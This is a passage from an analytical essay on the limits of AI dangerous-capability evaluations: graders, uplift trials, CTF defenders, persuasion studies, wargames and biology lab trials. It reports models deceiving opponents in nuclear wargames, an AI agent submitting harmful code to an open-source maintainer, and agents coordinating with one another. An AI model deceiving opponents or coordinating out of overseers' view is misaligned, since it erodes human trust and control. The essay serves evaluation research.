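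Graders may also give too much credit for fluent detail. One AI idea in Si and colleagues' study included a test on a dataset that did not exist. Another included a study with native speakers of several languages, which was a major reason for its high excitement score. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced that study with automatic scoring to save time and money. Six AI ideas had a human study replaced in this way. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell further than the human ideas' scores, so attractive but impractical proposals explain only part of the gap.

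A grader can make the opposite mistake and reject a sound plan because it is unfamiliar. If the rubric is based on known methods, a step that replaces one of them earns no marks. AISI had not expected the Astra models' attacks on Zero Energy to succeed, and experts who had seen only a written version of them might well have marked them as unworkable.

Using language models as graders would solve the shortage of experts but not necessarily this problem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models' reviews concentrate on technical validity and focus too little on novelty compared with expert reviews.

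### The person using the model

Despite these weaknesses, there is a good case for trials with people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that most attempts to draw dangerous material out of a model end once the material appears. These attempts don't establish whether anyone could use the material, or whether the same person could have managed with a search engine. People may ignore good advice, trust bad advice, or combine several flawed answers into something that works.

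Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, the AI system alone, and people using the system. RAND's study had no AI-only group. Without one, evaluators cannot tell whether participants improved the model's plan or just copied it. If the model alone does as well as the assisted group, a skilled user adds little, and a much less skilled one might get the same result.

They also argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. Evaluators who want to claim that a model is safe should decide beforehand how much uplift is tolerable, then show that the true effect is within that limit. The RAND trial would fail this test if the limit were half a point.

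For proxy tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking first whether performance on one harmless task predicts performance on similar ones. They propose that the proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. In Si and colleagues' study, the correlations between ratings before and after execution were all well below 0.5.

Even an accurate measure of uplift applies only to people like the participants. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), the American think tank CSIS argues that AI can add to the resources and skills that make a harmful outcome feasible, but that attackers start with different ones. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had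 succeeded, about 34% of the assisted group would have. Most of those people would still lack materials, equipment and practical skill, and laboratory trials with novices test how much that matters.

A state weapons programme may already have all of these things. A protocol that would teach a novice a great deal might teach its scientists nothing, or it might supply the one step that had held them up for a year. CSIS therefore recommends testing novices, experts, organisations and states separately, with and without the model. Anthropic's trials cover only some of these cases, and results from PhD-level volunteers working for four days are weak evidence about a state programme with its own laboratories and years to work.

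## People who respond: defenders, targets and accomplices

At every stage, the museum thieves' success depends on how other people react. A guard may notice them, the employee they are trying to deceive may become suspicious, and their driver may go to the police. An expert who grades a written plan has to guess these reactions, and in most CTF tasks nobody reacts.

### Two plans and a watchful target

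Suppose an attacker is choosing between two plans. Plan A succeeds 90% of the time if the defenders stay passive, but only 20% of the time if they react. Plan B is more discreet and succeeds 60% of the time against passive defenders and 50% of the time against defenders who react. If *q* is the probability that the defenders react, the overall chances of success are:

- Plan A: 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.9 − 0.7*q*
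- Plan B: 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q* = 0.6 − 0.1*q*

Both plans have a 55% chance of success when *q* is 0.5. At higher values of *q*, B is better. If the defenders react 80% of the time, for example, A succeeds 34% of the time and B 52%.

A test with passive defenders sets *q* to zero, so it ranks A 30 points ahead of B. This ranking is wrong for any target that reacts more than half the time. A model that always chose plans like A would get the best score on such a test, although a competent attacker would often prefer B.

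In practice, *q* depends partly on the plan. If A is noisy enough to provoke a reaction 80% of the time and B does so only 20%, the gap widens to 34% for A against 58% for B. A test without defenders doesn't measure either figure, so evaluators can't correct its scores afterwards.

Other people can also make a plan easier to carry out. For example, an employee may open a door for a stranger, so a test without employees can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

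### Who is present in each test

Three kinds of people matter most. Defenders try to detect the plan and adapt to it. Targets are the people whom the planner has to deceive or persuade. Accomplices are the people whom the planner has to recruit and trust. One person can change roles, as when a guard takes a bribe. Most tests include only one or two of these roles:

| Test | Defenders | Targets | Accomplices |
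|---|---|---|---|
| Most CTF tasks | None | None | None |
| Attack-and-defence CTFs | An opposing team | None | None outside the team |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Monitoring software at most | None | None |
| Persuasion experiments | None | Volunteers | None |
| Anthropic's office shop | None | Real customers | None |
| Diplomacy | Rival players | The same players | Allies among the same players |
| Nuclear-crisis games between models | A rival government played by a model | The same rival | None |

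### Defenders in attack-and-defence contests

In an attack-and-defence CTF, each team protects its own computer while trying to break into the other team's. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches between teams of AI agents. Both teams had identical computers, with weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Each team had one agent attacking and one defending, all using Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. Teams scored points for capturing flags and for keeping their own services running.

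The attackers broke into the opposing computer in 28.3% of 46 attempts, while the defenders repaired at least one weakness in 54.3%. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but repairing one weakness gives little protection. The defending agents also often damaged their own systems, for instance by changing login settings that were already correct.

Balassone and colleagues therefore tried stricter definitions of success. Only 23.9% of the defenders made a repair and kept every service available throughout, and 15.2% did both without the attacker ever getting in. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

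Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity and as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers, but 23 matches are too few to establish parity. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from defenders doing better by about 4 points to attackers doing better by 30. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the team urges defenders to adopt software of this kind.

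The study doesn't measure how much the defenders' reactions reduced the attackers' chances, because every attacker faced a defender. It is also hard to work out from the match results. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 computers on which the defender had repaired something (32%) and 5 of the other 21 (24%). Repairs are unlikely to have helped the attackers. More plausibly, weaknesses that were easy for one agent to find were also easy for the other, and some repairs may have come after the break-in. To measure the effect of a defence, researchers would need to run the same attacks on the same computers with and without a defender.

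Unlike a company's security team, agents in a 15-minute match also knew that an attack was under way. A real team may have weeks to notice an intruder but usually doesn't know whether there is one. A team in a match could learn about the opposing computer by examining its own, which few real attackers can do. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents. The result is weak evidence about newer models, such as the two that broke into AISI's Zero Energy range, which had nobody to act on an alert.

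### Persuading a stranger

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

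The AI systems did better than every group of people. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group, and how much larger the change was with AI:

| Human persuaders | Effect of the human persuaders (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
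| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had several advantages. They included four world champions, chose the topics, and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI systems' main advantage was probably how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and message length, they did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, more so than the number of accurate claims. Participants usually could not tell when a partner's claims were false.

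In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7p.

The effects mostly faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

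Winning a debate is different from sustaining a deception. The persuaders argued openly for a position, and their success did not depend on whether participants later checked the claims. A fraudster who pretends to be a colleague has to keep a false story consistent while the victim asks questions, calls the real colleague, or waits for a payment that never arrives. A single check that exposes the story can end the deception and alert other people.

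A fraud victim also has more to lose than a study participant. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. But participants lost nothing by changing a survey answer, and 21p is very little to give away. These results therefore don't show that an AI system could talk nearly half of its victims into handing over their savings.

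The experiments could also understate the danger. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade people with information, not to impersonate anyone or exploit their fears. A fraudster can contact thousands of people and needs only a few to respond, so the average effect is less relevant to fraud than to swaying an election.

In July 2026, a warier target, the maintainer of a real open-source project, refused harmful code from an AI agent that AISI was testing, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Maintainers often receive code from strangers, so they have more reason to be suspicious than volunteers in an experiment.

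### Customers who exploited the shopkeeper

People who deal with a planner also have their own aims. In Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic on a real shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it could search the web and talk to customers through Slack, the company's messaging service.

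Claudius, an AI agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, was good at finding suppliers but lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" to run such a business.

Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025, after switching to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, improving the tools, and opening shops in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business had become profitable but that people could still manipulate the shopkeeper. Wall Street Journal staff testing one of Anthropic's vending machines persuaded the model to give away almost everything, The Verge's Sato reported.

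Customers who make odd requests or invent stories are hard to reproduce in a simulated business. Its designers can write a rule for how sales fall as prices rise, but they would have to think of a request for tungsten cubes in advance. Real customers can also try one story after another until the shopkeeper believes them. A model that makes money in a simulation could therefore lose money running a real shop in an office.

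The shopkeeper's job was probably harder in this office than in most shops, though, because the customers were Anthropic employees who knew they were dealing with an AI system, and some of them enjoyed testing its limits. The later profit is also hard to attribute to better models, because Anthropic changed several things at once.

The museum thieves would face the opposite problem, because a buyer of stolen paintings has an incentive to cheat them. A model as easy to exploit as Claudius would be a poor choice to negotiate the sale, even if it had planned the theft well. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only whether AI systems could persuade people, so their results are no reason to expect that a model would resist the buyer's persuasion.

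### Accomplices

Accomplices are the hardest people to include in a test, because evaluators can't let a model recruit real people for a real crime. Diplomacy comes closest to testing recruitment, but its players choose their allies from six known people who have all agreed to play. A criminal has to find someone suitable and reveal at least part of the plan before knowing whether that person will join or call the police.

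Each accomplice can help with a plan but might also expose it. If each one has an independent 10% chance of giving the plan away, a plan with five accomplices stays secret 59% of the time, and a plan with ten stays secret 35% of the time. A model that can do the work of several specialists lets the planner use fewer people. It could therefore make a plan much safer for the attacker even if it were very bad at recruiting, and a test of its recruiting skill would not measure this.

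Other AI agents might also act as accomplices. In the July tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used things it had left behind. AISI cautions that it observed only a small number of events under very specific conditions. The agents also had the same task, whereas a criminal recruiting an accomplice often has to win over someone with different interests.

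### Models against human experts in wargames

In a wargame, players take the roles of governments or commanders in an imaginary crisis and respond to one another as it develops. Governments use wargames to study nuclear crises partly because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war with each other. Researchers now also use them to study language models.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by how the researchers described the scenario. The models also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. That failure would seriously weaken a harmful plan, since the best approach to a nervous opponent may be the worst approach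 to a stubborn one. However, these were early models, and the comparison doesn't show which choices would have worked better in a real crisis.

The way a crisis is presented can also determine whether a model answers at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested would make the choice as a move in an academic game. In that game, the other side has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, so a launch wins immediately. A model's choice there may reveal something about its inclinations, but it gives no evidence that the model can anticipate an opponent's response.

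### Nuclear crises with a model on each side

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, ran a more elaborate simulation in which opponents could respond. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and players did not have to do what they had announced.

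At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The players had to predict one another and manage their own reputations, and a harmful plan may require both. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. When the stakes were higher, it went further than it had announced 60% to 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see its record. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The figures would be the same if Claude tended to understate its more serious moves, so they are weak evidence of planned deception.

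The rules encouraged escalation. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated more, and a player with a large enough lead won. A restrained player therefore lost ground unless its opponent was equally restrained. Mutual destruction could occur only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, whereas a real government that launched first would have to worry about retaliation.

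GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Payne argues that a model can seem safe in one setting and be dangerous in another, which is a good reason to test under varied conditions. But the evidence is thin. If deadlines made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges.

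Chance also affected the most extreme outcomes. The simulation represented accidents by sometimes replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Accidents produced two of the three all-out nuclear attacks, both by GPT-5.2. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and criticises Payne for including them in the totals for the models' behaviour. The criticism is fair, although Payne states that GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action both times. A model's choices are better evidence of its ability to plan than the accidents that followed.

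Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames between language models provide data about language models, not about human conflict. They suggest that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about backing down or accepting defeat, so models have had fewer examples of restraint to learn from. Payne accepts that such simulations need checking against human reasoning before anyone can use them to study real crises.

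When models play every side, how well a plan works depends on the habits of the opposing models. If those models rarely back down, intimidation will look like a poor strategy, even though a frightened person might give in. If they overlook a pattern of misleading announcements, deception will look too easy, as may have happened in *Among Us*. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When it played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to the use of nuclear weapons and ended after 19 turns.

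Researchers could test whether models are adequate substitutes for human opponents by having a model play the same role against other models and against people. They would be adequate if the same plans succeeded against both. Otherwise, a win over another model would mainly be evidence about conflicts between AI systems, such as an attack on an automated defence.

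## Tacit knowledge: what written tests leave out

Even with no guards, police or treacherous accomplices to worry about, the museum thieves could fail because none of them has ever taken a large painting out of its frame. They could read about how to do it and still tear the canvas. They lack tacit knowledge, which many proxy tasks may measure badly because the tasks consist entirely of words.

### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

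The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea of tacit knowledge famous. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance, and a beginner who learns the physics will still fall off.

Some knowledge stays unwritten for a more ordinary reason, which is that nobody has got round to writing it down. The sociologist Harry Collins separated the possibilities in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010):

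- Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but people keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it. The museum's staff may all know that one of the alarms is faulty.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance or a sense of touch. A person can read a perfect description of the skill and still have to practise.
- Collective tacit knowledge comes from living or working among other people. It includes knowing how to walk through the staff corridors without looking out of place.

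A language model can pass on relational knowledge if its training data includes a written account of it, perhaps in an old forum post. It can describe a somatic skill, but the reader still has to practise it. But Collins did not think such skills were beyond machines. A robot could balance a bicycle by doing calculations that no rider could do in time.

In the 1970s, Collins interviewed scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. None had succeeded from written sources alone, and those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. But such contact can convey facts as well as skills, so it is hard to tell how much of the knowledge missing from the written sources could not have been written down.

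### Weapons programmes

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building nuclear weapons depends on knowledge that exists in people rather than in documents. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors, the weapons would in a sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to redo much of the work instead of copying it.

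Writing in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated. Experts can therefore misjudge how much practical work lies between an idea and a weapon. But a large job can need thousands of people even if all of it could be written down. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other things a country needs, including nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large project, so a slow programme may lack any of these rather than tacit knowledge.

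Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to developing biological weapons, and that an organisation's structure affects whether it can overcome this obstacle. Specialists have to work together for long enough to learn from one another, and the secrecy of a weapons programme tends to keep them apart.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example outside governments. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, the cult recruited talented scientists and received hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers. Its biological programme failed altogether, and its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, far fewer than an effective weapon might have killed in such a crowded place.

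Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, investigated the cult's chemical and biological weapons programmes, partly by interviewing members, some of them on death row. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", but that biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

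Comparing two programmes in the same cult is more informative than comparing a cult with a government, because both programmes had the same leaders and source of money. But this is only one cult, and its biologists may have been less able than its chemists.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, which Physics Today quotes, covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words. The historical cases can't show whether the missing knowledge could have been put into words. If Aum's biologists lacked tips that experienced people exchange in conversation, a language model might have supplied them, but it could have helped much less if they lacked hands-on practice.

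### The Virology Capabilities Test

The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a written test of practical laboratory knowledge. Virologists wrote and reviewed questions about experiments that had gone wrong, focusing on problems that people usually learn to solve in the laboratory. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives test results for an AI model called Beam.

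Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to identify all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

About three dozen experts averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, and METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores of 55% to 61% for more recent models, about the same as teams of leading virologists.

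These percentages make the experts look worse than they are. Suppose a question has seven statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The virologist gets the whole question right only 21% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 93% of the time gets the whole question right 60% of the time. The model makes about a third as many errors, which is a real advantage, but the virologist still judges most statements correctly.

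A more basic difficulty is that a written question can test only knowledge that can be written down, though nobody may have written it down before. VCT can therefore cover much of Collins's relational knowledge but very little somatic knowledge, since someone can know the right answer and still lack the manual skill to carry it out. The question also describes the failed experiment, whereas a beginner has to notice that something is wrong and decide which details are worth mentioning.

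Questions with images come closer to testing the skill of judging a sample by eye, but some testers leave them out. *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions in the full VCT, but Beam answered only the 107 that don't need images. The Hindustan Times gives a total of 322. Scores from different versions of VCT may not be comparable, and a text-only score omits the part that is hardest to learn by reading.

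### Novices in a laboratory

A high score on a test like VCT should mean that the model can help people do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of such help so far, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

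Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Staff gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and left them to work out which supplies they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The published percentages and ratios correspond to these numbers of people:

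| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 63 | 59 |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| Whole core sequence | 4 | 5 |

The rates for the core sequence, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, rest on only nine successes. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded and one more in the internet group had failed, the AI group would have had the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

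Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that AI would raise the success rate by about 22 percentage points, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 15. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better, which excludes both figures. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not greatly improve these novices' success rate, though it does not rule out a smaller effect in either direction.

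After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This estimate uses more of the data, but it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others.

A modest gain on each task could produce a larger gain across all of them. If AI multiplied the chance of completing each of three independent tasks by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The combined gain would be smaller if the same people tended to succeed at all three tasks.

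### Skill or bad advice

The results for individual tasks only partly fit the theory of tacit knowledge. Growing cells requires careful handling and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without one. The AI group did better and succeeded about six days sooner on average. If AI made no difference, a lead this large in its favour would still appear about 6% of the time.

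Assembling DNA depended more on information, because participants had to choose the right sequences and supplies. The models often recommended the wrong ones, and AI was no help overall. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers at SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

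If bad advice caused many of the failures, a more accurate model could have more effect without being any better at teaching manual skills, and the trial's results might go out of date quickly. The results would stay relevant longer if the main problem was the participants' lack of manual practice.

There is also some evidence that practical skill matters. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching a procedure teaches things that reading about it does not. The AI group's belief that the models were helping declined between the second and eighth weeks. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

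### Why written tests gave a different answer

Zhang and colleagues studied novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and found a much larger effect. Ten people without scientific backgrounds took the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, did longer tasks that involved programming. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which was higher than the experts' score.

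Zhang and colleagues describe the overall effect as 4.16 times greater accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is the fairer number to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.42. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, uses the 4.16 to suggest that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is still likely with the smaller figure, although the two studies' uncertainty ranges probably overlap slightly.

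The tasks explain the difference better than the choice of models does, because participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A written test requires only correct answers, which participants could copy from the model, while laboratory work also requires carrying out the procedure. On the written test, models working alone usually scored higher than the novices who used them.

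Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write the questions in tests like VCT, using the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. This is another reason a model's own score is weak evidence of how much it will help a beginner.

The groups without AI also differed in the feedback they got. People in the laboratory could see that their cells had died, watch another video and try again. People taking a written test had no such feedback, so a model could help them more.

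In a long virology exercise run by Zhang and colleagues, everyone received the most important research paper at the start, and the advantage of using AI disappeared. Participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without. The models may have helped on the other tests largely by finding information. However, Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the exercise's instructions, and models sometimes refused to help with it, so the result needs repeating.

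### Coaching and hired help

A model can help someone build practical skill gradually by looking at photographs of failed experiments and suggesting what to change, which is part of what a mentor does. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so they did not use this help. Participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the more confused participants may have asked for more help.

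Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under an experienced person's guidance. The comparison is probably right for the most delicate procedures, but the cell-growing results give reason not to assume it holds for every step. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher who helped create VCT, replies differently in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He sees a stark difference between typing a question and getting a combined answer, and trying to find the pieces with a search engine. The advantage of a combined answer is limited to knowledge that someone has written down.

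Attackers might also pay others to do the skilled work. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that people can outsource laboratory work in parts, with chatbots helping to coordinate it. Robots may further reduce the need for skilled workers. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%.

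Work of this kind suits a machine because each experiment produces a number to improve. When OpenAI tested whether a model could improve laboratory methods, it chose a routine procedure for joining DNA because the ingredients were controlled and the aim was easy to measure. A harmful project may include steps that are much harder to control and measure. Hiring a laboratory also brings in people who, like accomplices, might expose the plan.

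### People and models the trial did not cover

The laboratory trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one process. It was harder in other ways, because they could not ask a friend for help or study outside the sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

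The trial's participants were also all beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Someone who already has the manual skills may need only the information a model can provide. In METR's account, a member of the trial's team calls for trials with experts but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and researchers would have to define success for work nobody has done before.

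Models have improved since mid-2025, at least on VCT, but no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year to check whether written tests still predict their results well. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a written test of biological research skills. Finding people who can organise a trial is a bigger obstacle than money.

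A repeat of the trial could change expert opinion considerably. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift. Relative to the success rate of the first trial's internet group, fivefold uplift would mean that about a third of the novices completed the core sequence.

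### Know-how in crime and organisations

Tacit knowledge should be less of an obstacle in hacking than in biology. A model can enter commands itself, so it doesn't have to teach anyone, and developers can let it practise on simulated computers until it succeeds. It may pick up skills this way that nobody has written down. Mythos Preview may have done so on ExploitBench, where it succeeded with a method that two experts had dismissed as too complex. A cyber range tests such skills directly, whereas VCT tests a virologist's skills only through written questions.

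Organisations have unwritten knowledge of their own. A fraudster who wants a company to make a false payment may need to know which manager never checks invoices and which rules the staff ignore. Most of this is relational knowledge that any employee could explain, but it is unlikely to be in a model's training data. The model would have to get it from an insider or the company's private messages.

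Criminal groups also have to pass skills on to new members, and Ouagrham-Gormley's point about secrecy probably applies to them too. A model that could do the skilled work would reduce the need for this training. There is much less evidence about crime than about laboratories, but part of the problem would be safe to test. Researchers could give a model a fictional company's official procedures, simulate staff who habitually depart from them, and test whether the model detects the difference before its plan depends on it.

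## Long duration: errors, detection and recovery

Suppose the museum thieves have all the skills they need and a plan with 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time. If they can't repair any errors, the whole plan succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). If they can repair nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand fails for good, and the plan succeeds about 90% of the time.

Suppose that every step works, but each one carries a 1% chance that somebody notices the thieves and calls the police. Being good at repairs doesn't help with that, so the plan again succeeds 37% of the time. Over a long plan, the same small risk at each step can cause minor setbacks or make failure likely, depending on whether the planner can continue afterwards.

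These figures assume that the steps are independent, which they rarely are. A wrong floor plan can spoil a dozen later steps. A guard who has noticed one odd thing will watch more closely, and going back for a forgotten tool gives the guard a second look. But dependence can also make success more likely. If half of all plans consist of steps that never fail and half consist of steps that succeed 98% of the time, the average step succeeds 99% of the time, but 57% of the plans succeed because all the failures occur in the harder half.

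### Retries and resets

The rules of a test can affect the result as much as the planner's ability does. A planner with a 37% chance of completing the plan has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. If the testers instead allow a second try at any step that fails, the planner completes about 99% of plans. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers report how many attempts and retries they allowed.

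A reset also removes the consequences of failure. The guard no longer remembers what he saw, and the thieves have back the money they spent. Resets are realistic for an attacker who can practise on a copy of the target, but much less so for one who has a single target and no copy.

Models have become better at recovering from their own mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) examined 63 failed runs on software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In 12 of 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 could do more of the tasks and so failed at harder ones.

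### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, the most widely used measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

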